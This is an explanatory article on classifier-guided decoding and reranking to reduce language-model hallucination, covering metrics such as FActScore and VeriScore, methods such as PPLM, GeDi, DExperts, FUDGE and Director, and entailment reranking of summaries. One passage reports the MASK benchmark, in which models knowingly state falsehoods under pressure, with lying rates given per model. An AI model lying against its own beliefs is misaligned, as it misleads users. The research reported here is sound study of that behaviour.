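# Classifier-guided decoding and reranking to reduce hallucination in language models

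## What decoding does and what counts as a hallucination

Classifier-guided decoding and reranking are methods for making a language model state fewer falsehoods without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that continues a text. Some of its continuations are hallucinations, fluent statements that are false or that nothing in its source material supports. In both methods a second model, the scorer, rates possible continuations, and the system favours those with high ratings. Classifier-guided decoding applies the ratings while the language model is still writing. In reranking, also known as best-of-n, the language model finishes several answers and the system keeps the one with the highest rating. Neither method changes the weights (the numbers learned in training) of the language model, which is called the base model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Tokens*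 that one reason for the interest in such methods is that fine-tuning a model with tens of billions of parameters takes a great deal of computing power.

### From probabilities to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a score for every token in the vocabulary based on the prefix, which is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. Decoding means picking a token from this distribution, appending it to the prefix and repeating until the text ends.

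Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is", and suppose that only three tokens are in the running: "Sydney", "Canberra" and "a". Give them the scores 3, 2 and 0, which Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use for a three-token example of their own. The probability of a token $v$ with score $s(v)$ is

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(s(v)/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(s(u)/\tau)},$$

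where $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. At $\tau = 1$, "Sydney" gets 0.705, "Canberra" 0.26 and "a" 0.035.

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, so it writes "Sydney" on every run, although the model gives the right answer, "Canberra", a quarter of the probability. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it writes "Canberra" about one time in four. A lower temperature sharpens the distribution, and at 0.5 the probability of "Sydney" rises to 0.88. A higher temperature flattens it, and at 2 "Sydney" falls to 0.55 while "a" rises to 0.12. Two common variants remove unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and nucleus (or top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, "a" is removed and the two cities share its probability.

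Beam search keeps several prefixes at once, extends each by every possible token and retains the few with the highest total probability. Suppose that the most likely next token after "Sydney" has probability 0.3, while a full stop after "Canberra" has 0.9. The best two-token continuation through "Sydney" then has probability 0.705 × 0.3, or 0.21, and "Canberra." has 0.26 × 0.9, or 0.23. A search that keeps two prefixes therefore ends on the true sentence, but only by luck, because it would end on Sydney if the 0.3 and the 0.9 were swapped.

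Searching more thoroughly for likely text doesn't reliably produce better text. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024) reviews evidence that exact search for the most probable output often gave an empty translation in machine-translation experiments, and that greedy decoding can get stuck in repetition. It compares the problem to flipping a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, even though a typical sequence is about half tails. Sampling, by contrast, sometimes draws tokens whose probability the model overestimates.

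These rules differ in how they use the probabilities, but none of them involves checking facts about Australia. The probabilities reflect which words tend to follow which in the training text, so a common mistake can have a higher probability than a correct answer that appears less often.

### Unsupported, false and dishonest statements

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) opens with a case in which a passage names the previous holder of an office and a user asks who holds it today. A model that copies the name is faithful to the passage but wrong about who holds the office now. The correct answer is the successor's name, which the passage doesn't support. If the user had asked who held the office according to the document, the copied name would have been correct.

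A contextual hallucination is a statement that the supplied document, knowledge or image does not support. A factual error is a false statement, even if the supplied text supports it. If a passage names an office-holder who has since been replaced, copying that name is a factual error but not a contextual hallucination. Giving the successor's name is a contextual hallucination, although it is factually correct. A scorer that rewards agreement with the passage will therefore push the model towards the outdated name.

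Terminology in the literature varies more than these definitions suggest. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the common terms "faithfulness hallucination" and "factuality hallucination". *HalluLens* (2025) reserves "hallucination" for inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, and treats factuality separately. Under that definition, a model trained on text up to 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics has made a factual error but has not hallucinated.

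Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace how the meaning of the word has changed. It first referred to machine translations that had little or no connection to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any span that the document does not support, even if the span is true, and later work extended it to false statements in general. Liu and colleagues propose that every use of the word depends on a reference that determines what is true, a specification of what the model can see, and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. In their example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where Holmes lives answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher may count this answer as a hallucination, while a question-answering researcher may not. A claim that some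 technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reference and the policy are specified.

Their definition counts a claim as a hallucination only if the reference contradicts it; a claim that can't be checked against the reference is "unknown". The older usage in summarisation and the definition of contextual hallucination above also count unsupported additions. A method that removes only contradictions can therefore score well under their definition but look mediocre under the other two.

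Honesty differs from accuracy because it concerns whether a model's statements match what the model itself represents as true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test for it in *The MASK Benchmark*. They treat the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions as its belief, then compare it with the model's answer under pressure, when a prompt gives it a reason to misstate the fact. A model is accurate if its belief is true, and it lies if it makes a statement that conflicts with its belief so that someone will accept that statement.

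A model can be honest and still be wrong. If it answers "Sydney" to every neutral question about Australia's capital, and also sends a traveller who wants to visit the capital to Sydney, then it represents "Sydney" as true and is honest when it says so. A model that answers "Canberra" to neutral questions but writes "Sydney" in a brochure because the prompt asks it to promote the city is accurate but dishonest. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Among the ten models of early 2025 that they list, lying rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These rates were measured under deliberate pressure and don't estimate how often the models lie in ordinary use.

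A good result from guided decoding can show that the whole system is more accurate, but not that the base model is more honest. For example, a scorer might get the answer "Canberra" from a model that still represents Sydney as Australia's capital.

### Where a scorer can act

The scorer may be an attribute classifier, which estimates the probability that a text has some property, or an entailment model, which checks whether a source supports a statement. It may also be a probe, a small classifier that takes the base model's internal activations or attention weights as input, or a reward model, which developers train on comparisons between answers. Each type outputs a rating, which can take effect at three points.

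| Point of action | What the scorer rates | What the system does | What it needs from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | Candidate tokens, each appended to the prefix | Raises or lowers each token's probability, then picks one | Next-token probabilities at every step |
| Chunk or sentence | Several short continuations of one prefix | Keeps the best and continues from there | The ability to continue from a chosen prefix |
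| Complete answer | Several finished answers to one prompt | Returns the best | Finished text |

A typical token-level rule multiplies the base model's probability by an exponential of the rating. In the notation of *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the new probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp(w\,r)$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the base model's probability, $r$ the rating and $w$ a weight. If a scorer gives "Canberra" a rating of 1 and the other two tokens 0, a weight of 2 raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.26 to 0.72, so greedy decoding now picks the right answer.

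Reranking does not change the model's probabilities, so it can succeed only if the right answer is among the samples. With "Canberra" at 0.26, four independent samples all miss it about 30% of the time, and sixteen all miss it less than 1% of the time. If the base model gave the right answer a probability of one in a thousand, sixteen samples would almost never include it, so even a perfect scorer could rarely select it.

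Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, compare all three points of action on a frozen base model. A scorer can rate a finished answer directly, but at the level of tokens or chunks it has only a prefix and must estimate the rating that the finished answer will get. A function that makes this estimate is called a value function. The advantage of working in chunks is that the user waits for only one chunk at a time, whereas the user of a reranker waits for every candidate to finish. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the chunk-level method becomes best-of-n when a chunk is as long as the whole answer.

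Welleck and colleagues observe that commercial interfaces increasingly omit next-token probabilities. Without these, an outside user can still rerank finished answers, but only the provider or someone who runs the model can use token-level guidance.

### What the measures count

Whether any of this reduces hallucination depends on the yardstick, and the common ones reward different behaviour.

The usual test for contextual hallucination is whether the source entails the generated statement, meaning that anyone who accepts the source must accept the statement. An entailment model estimates whether this relation holds. Liu and colleagues give the example of an article in which a company's revenue of $2.1 billion misses analysts' expectations. A summary claiming that revenue exceeded expectations fails the test. A summary that gives only the revenue figure would pass, although it omits that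 the company missed expectations. Statements that are irrelevant to the user's question or repeat the article's mistakes would also pass, as long as they are faithful to the article.

For long answers, researchers more often split the text into claims and count. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, break a response into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and check every one against a knowledge source. The score of a response $y$ with the set of facts $A_y$ is the supported share:

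$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that the source supports}}{|A_y|}.$$

A model's FActScore is the average over only the prompts to which it responds, so abstentions don't lower it. On biographies of 183 people, checked against Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and abstained on 14.2% of the prompts. Its score would have been 50.0% if each abstention had counted as a zero. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the measure covers precision and not recall, so a model can improve its score by writing less. Stopping early also helps because precision fell towards the end of the biographies for every system they tested. Facts that have nothing to do with the prompt count against the score, at least in the human version, where annotators mark them.

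*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) is meant to correct the bias towards short answers. It extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out advice, opinion and fiction, and checks each one against Google Search results. If $S$ of the $n$ extracted claims are supported, precision is $P = S/n$ and recall is $R = \min(S/K, 1)$, where $K$ is the number of claims expected in a full answer. The score is their harmonic mean, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. If $K$ is 20, an answer with four claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and an $F_1$ of 0.33. An answer with twenty claims, fifteen of them supported, has a precision of 0.75 and an $F_1$ of 0.75. VeriScore therefore ranks the long answer higher, whereas FActScore would rank the short one higher.

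This kind of recall counts any supported claim towards $K$, so an answer can replace the one fact the user needed with true trivia and still get the same score. Papers also define $K$ differently. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims extracted from all the models' responses in a domain, whereas *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, so VeriScores from different papers may not be on the same scale. An unsupported claim is also not necessarily false. When annotators checked 320 claims by hand, they found 144 unsupported. The search results contradicted only nine of these and were inconclusive for the rest.

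The CHAIR metric is specific to image captions and has two versions. The instance version is the share of objects named in the captions that are not in the image, and the other is the share of captions that name at least one such object. For a single caption that mentions a dog, a frisbee and a bench, when only the bench is missing from the image, the first is one third and the second is one. Huang points out that neither version covers every attribute or relation, so a brown dog described as black can go uncounted, and that shorter captions may score better while omitting objects worth mentioning.

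Short factual questions have reference answers, but scoring them is still difficult when a model can decline to answer. SimpleQA, a set of short fact-seeking questions that OpenAI published in 2024, grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right, it is wrong on 40% of them. If another answers only 50 and gets 40 right, it is wrong on 20% of the questions it answers and 10% of all the questions, but it gives 20 fewer correct answers than the first. Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, and a single accuracy figure does not show the tradeoff between fewer errors and more correct answers.

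TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its open-ended version scores truth and informativeness separately, because an empty answer contains nothing false. Ren and colleagues add that benchmarks of this kind mostly measure accuracy, even when people use them to measure honesty. Truth and informativeness scores can move in opposite directions. Huang cites an experiment that applied DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts a model's last layer with an earlier one, to LLaMA-33B. Informativeness rose from 69.0% to 92.4%, while the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1%.

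## Reweighting the next token with an attribute classifier

When a token-level scorer is a classifier, Bayes' theorem gives the factor by which it multiplies each candidate token's probability. Researchers developed the main versions of this method between 2019 and 2022, mostly on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that is tiny by current standards. They wanted to control topic, sentiment, formality and toxicity, and none of their experiments measured factual accuracy.

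### The rule and its cost

Suppose that a reply begins "Your plan is" and that the base model gives the next word "stupid" a probability of 0.5, "risky" 0.3 and "bold" 0.2. The operator wants a polite reply. A classifier estimates, for each word, the probability that the finished reply will be polite if it continues from there: 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. Write $x$ for the prefix, $v$ for a candidate token and $a$ for the event that the finished text has the wanted attribute. Bayes' theorem gives

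$$P(v \mid x, a) = \frac{P(v \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, v)}{P(a \mid x)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so we don't need to estimate it separately. We can multiply each candidate's base probability by the classifier's probability and rescale the products to sum to one. Here the products are 0.10, 0.24 and 0.18, which sum to 0.52, so the new probabilities are 0.19, 0.46 and 0.35. Greedy decoding now picks "risky" instead of "stupid".

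Most implementations add an exponent $\omega$ that sets the strength of the guidance:

$$P_\omega(v \mid x, a) \propto P(v \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, v)^{\omega}.$$

| Next word | Base probability | Classifier score | $\omega = 1$ | $\omega = 2$ | $\omega = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| risky | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| bold | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

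At an exponent of 0, the classifier has no effect. An exponent of 2 nearly eliminates "stupid", and at an exponent of 4, "bold" overtakes "risky" because its slightly higher score outweighs its lower base probability. Replacing "risky" with "bold" makes the reply a little more polite, but it also changes the claim about the plan.

This is the exponential rule from the previous section, with the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the rating and $\omega$ as the weight. The same form also describes models trained with a reward. Only $\omega = 1$ follows from Bayes' theorem. A higher exponent counts the same evidence more than once, as if several independent classifiers had agreed. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, leave the exponent out for this reason, but Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues (2022), in *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation*, found it crucial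 in practice.

The main obstacle to applying the rule directly is the amount of computation it takes. An ordinary classifier returns one score per text, so it would have to run once for every candidate token at every step, and a vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens. The methods differ largely in how they avoid this computation.

### Steering through the activations

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which changes the base model's internal state so that the model itself gives suitable tokens a higher probability, rather than scoring candidates one by one. A transformer, the type of network behind these language models, stores a set of numbers (keys and values) for every earlier token and uses them to predict the next one. At each step, PPLM computes the classifier's score and the gradient of its logarithm with respect to those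 stored numbers, which is the direction that raises the score fastest. It moves the numbers a short way in that direction, repeats this 3 to 10 times, and samples a token from the resulting distribution, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

PPLM requires very little training. For topics, the scorer is a list of words, and its score is the log of their total next-token probability. For sentiment, the scorer is a single layer on top of the base model's internal representations, with about a thousand parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million in the base model. Unconstrained gradient steps produce improbable, nonsensical text that still scores well, so PPLM penalises divergence from the original next-token distribution and blends the original probabilities back in before sampling.

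Dathathri and colleagues measured the effect of the gradient steps separately from that of reranking several samples by the same score. Human raters judged whether each text had the requested topic or sentiment.

| Variant | On topic | Correct sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one sample | 11.1% | 19.3% |
| GPT-2, reranked samples | 15.8% | 41.5% |
| Gradient steps, one sample | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Gradient steps, reranked samples | 51.7% | 73.7% |

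Reranking alone did little for topic but more than doubled the success rate for sentiment. Dathathri and colleagues explain that an unguided model produces negative sentences, for example, fairly often, whereas on-topic text is rarer. The two techniques work well together because guided sampling produces more good candidates to rerank. In the sentiment task, raters' average fluency score fell from 3.54 out of 5 for plain GPT-2 to 2.79 with gradient steps alone, then recovered to 3.29 when reranking was added.

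The evidence that PPLM reduces toxicity is mixed. On adversarial prompts, which an attacker has optimised to provoke racist output, PPLM cut the share of toxic continuations from 63.6% to 4.6%. On three ordinary prompts that each named an ethnic or religious group, the share fell for two (from 10% to 6% and from 12% to 4%) and rose for the third (from 8% to 10%). *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports a later and much larger test, in which PPLM made almost no difference to toxicity on ordinary prompts.

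PPLM is also slow, because every gradient step needs a forward and a backward pass through the large model. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) measured 3.1 seconds per token for PPLM with ten steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, about fifty times the 0.06 seconds that GPT-2 takes on its own.

### Language models as classifiers

GeDi gets the classifier's score for the whole vocabulary at once by using a second language model as the classifier. Krause and colleagues fine-tune a GPT-2 of 345 million parameters on labelled text, with a code at the start of each example that marks its class, such as positive or negative. The result is a class-conditional language model, which predicts the next token of a text given its class. Bayes' theorem turns this around into the probability of the class given the text:

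$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c)}{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c) + P(\bar{c})\,P(x_{1:t} \mid \bar{c})},$$

where $c$ is the wanted class and $\bar{c}$ its opposite. If the positive code gives a token a probability of 0.06 and the negative code 0.02, and the two classes were equally likely up to that point, the text with that token appended is positive with probability 0.06/0.08, or 0.75. Every forward pass of a language model yields probabilities for all tokens, so two passes, one per code, are enough to score the entire vocabulary. Krause and colleagues put the saving at around ten thousandfold compared with running a classifier on each candidate. In practice they also adjust the formula for the length of the text, use an exponent above 1 and discard candidates with low class probabilities.

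Comparing the two codes also cancels out whatever they have in common. A model trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under either code, so the word scores near 0.5 and gets no boost. This matters because labelled data usually comes from a narrow domain. When Krause and colleagues used the class-conditional model itself to continue the openings of book chapters in a positive tone, raters said that 61% of the results resembled film reviews, compared with 2% when the same model guided GPT-2.

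Guidance raised the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds. GeDi raised the positivity of the book texts from 3.18 to 3.65 out of 5 when steering towards positive, and lowered it to 1.98 when steering towards negative. The corresponding scores for PPLM were 3.53 and 2.62. Average toxicity fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, and raters found no loss of linguistic quality. Topic control also worked, most clearly for business news, where relevance rose from 1.95 to 4.41 out of 5.

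DExperts uses two separately fine-tuned language models, an expert trained on text with the wanted attribute and an anti-expert trained on text with the unwanted one. It doesn't compute a class probability at all, but multiplies the base probability by the ratio of the two models' predictions:

$$\tilde{P}(v \mid x) \propto P(v \mid x)\left(\frac{P^{+}(v \mid x)}{P^{-}(v \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

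A token with probability 0.06 under the expert and 0.02 under the anti-expert is weighted by a factor of 3, or 9 at the strength $\alpha = 2$ that Liu and colleagues chose for toxicity. Unlike a class probability, this ratio has no upper limit, so a token with a probability near zero under the anti-expert could get a very large boost. DExperts guards against this by first restricting the candidates to tokens that nucleus sampling from the base model would keep.

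Generating each token takes one pass through the base model and one through each of the two helpers, but the helpers can be small. Helpers built from the smallest GPT-2 reduced toxicity slightly more than helpers built from the large one. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning on one GPU, Liu and colleagues roughly matched GeDi's toxicity level. They also applied the helpers to a small version of GPT-3 without access to its weights. OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens, but the helpers still reduced the probability of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts from 0.515 to 0.111.

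Sentiment was harder to control when the prompt favored the opposite sentiment. Liu and colleagues selected prompts for which all 25 of GPT-2's continuations were negative. DExperts made 36% of the continuations positive. Pushing a model away from one kind of text does not determine what it will write instead, and when the base model replaced the positive expert, leaving only the negative anti-expert, 4% of the continuations were positive.

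### Predicting how the text will end

The scores in the politeness example were predictions about the finished reply. For some attributes, the method works only if the classifier makes such predictions instead of judging just the words so far. Yang and Klein's FUDGE (short for "future discriminators") therefore trains its classifier on unfinished text. Each labelled example is cut after every token, and all of the resulting prefixes get the label of the complete text, so the classifier learns to estimate from a prefix whether the complete text will have the attribute. The classifier can be a small recurrent network, and it runs only on the base model's 200 most likely candidates at each step. FUDGE requires access to the base model's next-token probabilities but not its weights or gradients.

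Rhyming couplets show the benefit of looking ahead. FUDGE receives the first line of a Shakespeare couplet and must write a second line that has ten syllables in the right metre, rhymes with the first and ends a sentence. In one example the line has to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables FUDGE could write "clear", but the rhyme would then fall on the eighth syllable, so it writes "pretty" first and "clear" lands on the tenth. Three classifiers (for metre, rhyme and sentence ending) guide the choice, and FUDGE adds their log-probabilities, assuming that the three properties are independent.

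FUDGE met all three requirements in 44% of 154 couplets, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for plain GPT-2 or PPLM. Shakespeare's lines scored only 45% because the automatic checker rejects archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes, so his score is a poor benchmark. In the topic task, human raters found 74% of FUDGE's texts on topic, against 45% for PPLM, and FUDGE generated a full set of 420 texts in 15 minutes instead of a few hours.

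The third task was to translate informal Spanish into more formal English. Yang and Klein compared FUDGE with a pipeline that translates first and then rewrites the result in a formal style. The pipeline raised the average formality score from 0.45 to 0.96, but its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, fell from 17.0 to 7.9 because the rewriting lost much of the meaning. FUDGE raised formality only to 0.51, but its BLEU score rose slightly to 18.0.

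Sitdikov and colleagues asked whether the special training is necessary. Their method, CAIF, applies an ordinary classifier downloaded from a public repository to the 100 most likely candidates. The following table shows their toxicity results alongside those of Liu and colleagues. Both teams counted how often at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt was toxic, but they used different classifiers to measure toxicity. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to a larger language model, and lower values usually indicate more fluent text.

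| Method | Perplexity | Toxic at least once, judge of Liu and colleagues | Toxic at least once, judge of Sitdikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unguided | 25.5 | 52.0% | 43.1% |
| PPLM | 32.6 | 51.8% | 40.0% |
| GeDi | 60.0 | 21.7% | 11.2% |
| DExperts | 32.4 | 12.8% | 7.5% |
| CAIF | 15.0 | – | 3.3% |

The first four rows have the same perplexities in both papers, so Sitdikov and colleagues probably rescored the same texts. If so, changing the judge alone nearly halved the figure for GeDi but left the ranking unchanged. CAIF's low perplexity is partly due to its sampling rule, top-k with k = 20. When Sitdikov and colleagues used the same rule with DExperts, its perplexity dropped to 20.2.

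The form in which the score enters the formula turned out to matter as much as its source. A toxicity classifier outputs the probability $p$ that a text is toxic, so Bayes' theorem calls for the factor $1 - p$. This factor is 0.99 for a candidate with $p = 0.01$ and 0.8 for one with $p = 0.2$, so it hardly separates them. Sitdikov and colleagues instead raised $p$ to a negative power. With an exponent of −1, the factors are 100 and 5, which favours the cleaner candidate twentyfold. This version has no Bayesian justification but gave less toxic and more fluent text. They could also skip the classifier with negligible loss at about half of the steps, those where the base model already gave one token a fairly high probability.

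An off-the-shelf classifier probably does well here because toxicity tends to show as soon as the offending word appears. It would be of little use for rhyme, which can't be judged from the first nine syllables of a line.

### A classifier inside the generator

*DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for a second model by giving one transformer two output layers. One produces the usual next-token distribution. The other produces, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that the text will belong to the wanted class if that token comes next. Both layers use the same internal representation, so scoring the whole vocabulary takes only one extra layer and almost no extra time. Training alternates between ordinary text, which trains the language-model layer, and labelled text, which trains the classifier layer. At each generation step, the system multiplies the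 two outputs, with an exponent on the classifier's.

A drawback of joint training is that it changes the shared weights, so the standard version of Director does not guide the decoding of a frozen base model. However, Arora and colleagues also tested a variant that freezes everything except the classifier layer.

They compared it with reranking, FUDGE and PACER in two dialogue tasks. PACER reweights tokens as FUDGE does and then reranks the finished candidates. In the first task, the system replies to toxic messages from Wikipedia discussions and should stay civil. In the second, it should avoid contradicting earlier parts of the conversation. A separate classifier judges the replies.

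| System | Safe replies | Seconds per reply | Replies without contradiction | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60.7% | 0.23 | 77.0% | 0.20 |
| Reranking | 74.6% | 0.25 | 87.0% | 0.20 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 1.99 | 88.0% | 7.35 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 3.73 | 91.5% | 7.56 |
| Director | 90.3% | 0.32 | 92.1% | 0.19 |
| Director, base frozen | 77.5% | 0.52 | 91.4% | 0.24 |

Director performs best on both tasks and runs at nearly the speed of the base model. The quality of its ordinary conversation, measured by word overlap with reference replies, stayed about the same. Human raters also found Director safer, judging 107 out of 150 of its replies safe, against 54 for the base model. A version with an extra training term, which keeps the classifier's outputs for unlabelled tokens near 0.5, reached 93.3% and 94.2%.

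The frozen variant is the fairer comparison for anyone who can't retrain the base model, and its lead is much smaller. On safety, it beats reranking by about three points, so most of Director's advantage on that task came from changing the base model's weights, which the other methods don't change.

The comparison may also understate FUDGE's performance. Arora and colleagues let it choose among only the top 10 tokens, where Yang and Klein had used 200, and they describe its guidance as a plain multiplication of probabilities, whereas Director's best safety model used an exponent of 5. Still, reranking scored within a point of FUDGE on contradictions, took a thirty-sixth of the time, and clearly beat it on safety. Guiding every token therefore does not guarantee better results than choosing among finished replies. The safety comparison may have favored the reranker, however, because the paper's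 appendix describes the reranker's classifier and the safety judge as the same model. If that is right, Director beat a system that selected replies with the same model that judged them.

### From tone to truth

Krause and colleagues suggested that GeDi might one day filter out misinformation, "with the right training data". They also concluded that it may be possible to generate text with any attribute that a classifier can detect accurately. The derivation doesn't require $a$ to be a matter of tone, so the rule also applies to truth. With a perfect estimate of the probability that a finished answer will be true, the rule would steer a model away from false answers, but that estimate is hard to get.

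Topic, sentiment and toxicity are largely visible in the text, but factual accuracy often is not. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" are equally neutral, formal and on topic, so a classifier that sees only these features gives them the same score. Multiplying both probabilities by the same number leaves "Sydney" ahead by 0.705 to 0.26. A scorer can separate the two only if it encodes the fact or has access to a source that states it.

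That limits what the experiments on small scorers can show about hallucination. The smallest GPT-2 could steer larger models away from insults because recognising an insult takes much less ability than writing a good paragraph, and about 650 examples were enough to teach it to do so. A small model could not learn the rest of the world's facts from a comparable sample of true statements, and the base model, which has seen far more text, may well know more of them than its scorer does. Supplying a document makes the scorer's task easier because it can then compare two texts instead of recalling facts.

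That kind of comparison requires a different classifier, however. In the translation task, Yang and Klein reasonably assume that formality is independent of what the Spanish source means, so their classifier can read the English alone. This assumption fails for contextual hallucination, because the same summary sentence can be faithful to one article and unfaithful to another. The classifier has to read the source together with the prefix, and its training data must contain sources, texts and judgements of how they relate. Later work that uses FUDGE as a baseline for groundedness, meaning support from a supplied source, has to account for this dependence on the source.

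Guidance also has fewer chances to prevent a factual error than to correct tone, because the error may occupy a single token. A hostile paragraph usually contains many hostile words, so a classifier that misses one can catch the next, and guidance that comes slightly late still improves the paragraph. A biography, however, may be wrong only in the year of birth. If the scorer does not penalize the wrong year when it is generated, later guidance cannot repair the error, and the continuation may build on it.

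Guidance towards an unrelated attribute can even make a text less true. Liu and colleagues used DExperts to rewrite sentences in a different tone. Steered towards negative sentiment, the system turned a statement that oat milk is tasty and good for the environment into one that it is toxic and bad for the environment. The new sentence had the requested tone, but at least one of the two must be wrong about the environment. Steered towards the topic of science, PPLM continued "The potato" with a claim that recent reports had found many harmful health issues, and then mentioned researchers from Johns Hopkins University. Its word list rewards scientific vocabulary whether or not such reports exist. Director answered an obscene insult about a man by denying it and adding that he was a nice guy. The reply was safe, but the system had no information about him.

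Huang therefore does not count a change in sentiment or style as evidence of factual improvement. Of these experiments, Director's contradiction task is the closest to hallucination, because whether a reply is contradictory depends on earlier text. It gives some reason to expect that token-level guidance can reduce conflicts with a supplied source. But a reply can agree with everything said so far and still be false or unsupported, and a vague reply is unlikely to contradict anything. Arora and colleagues noticed that Director's answers tended to become more generic in the safety task.

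Several related methods do target factual errors but use no classifier to choose tokens. Context-aware decoding runs the base model twice at each step, with and without the supplied passage, and favours tokens whose probability the passage raises. DoLa contrasts predictions from different layers, based on the idea that factual knowledge emerges late in the network. These comparisons replace the expert and anti-expert of DExperts, but neither directly measures truth. Huang points out that context-aware decoding can boost a wrong date in the passage, and that a prediction can grow stronger from layer to layer because the model is becoming more confident in a mistake. Activation editing acts earlier, adding a fixed or computed change to the model's internal state before it predicts the next token. Some versions use probes to decide where to make the change, but not to rate candidates. In one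 experiment that Huang cites, editing selected attention heads of Meta's LLaMA-7B raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%. The same edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its average loss per token from 2.16 to 2.41.

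## Ranking complete answers with entailment models and reward models

The base model first writes several complete answers, so the reranker doesn't have to estimate how an answer will end. The reranker can compare every sentence of each answer with the source. Summarisation researchers tried this early because a summary always comes with the document it has to agree with.

### Choosing summaries by entailment

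In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) tested whether off-the-shelf entailment models could pick out the correct summary from several candidates. They first measured how common errors were by having crowdworkers check 100 news summaries from each of three systems against the articles. The crowdworkers marked every sentence that the article contradicted or did not contain, and a single marked sentence made the whole summary incorrect. By this standard, the two newer systems got 25% and 26% of their summaries wrong, compared with 8% for an older system that stayed closer to the article's wording. Many errors joined the subject of one clause to the predicate of another. For example, one article reported that a duchess was about to have her second child, but the summary described her son, Prince George, as giving birth.

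An entailment model takes two sentences and returns the probability $N(d, s)$ that the first, $d$, entails the second, $s$. For a document $D$ and a summary $S$ with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$, Falke and colleagues compute

$$\text{score}(S) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{d \in D} N(d, s_j).$$

The formula scores each summary sentence against the source sentence that supports it best, then averages these scores over the summary. The average can hide an error. A summary with four sentences at 0.95 and one at 0.30 scores 0.82, so it ranks above one with all five at 0.80, even though one unsupported sentence is enough to make a summary incorrect. The formula may also penalise a true sentence that combines facts from two source sentences, since neither entails it alone.

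For the main experiment, the researchers took five candidate summaries for each of 200 articles from a beam search of width 100, and crowdworkers labelled all 1,000 as correct or incorrect. For 107 articles, the five included both correct and incorrect summaries, so a perfect scorer would always have ranked a correct one first. The table shows how often an incorrect summary came first, and how many articles gained or lost a correct first choice compared with the original order.

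| Ranking method | Incorrect summary first | Articles improved | Articles worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original beam search | 42.1% | – | – |
| Random order | 50.7% | 16 | 26 |
| Decomposable attention | 51.4% | 13 | 23 |
| SSE | 45.8% | 18 | 22 |
| ESIM | 39.3% | 23 | 20 |
| InferSent | 38.3% | 24 | 20 |
| BERT | 28.0% | 25 | 10 |

Two of the five entailment models did worse than the original order, and two did slightly better. Only BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text, made a substantial difference, and it still left more than half of the errors. ESIM's net gain of three articles did not carry over to new data. When Falke and colleagues used ESIM to choose among all 100 beam candidates for each of 100 test articles, the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. They did not yet have the BERT model when they ran this test, so its better result comes only from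 the 107 articles.

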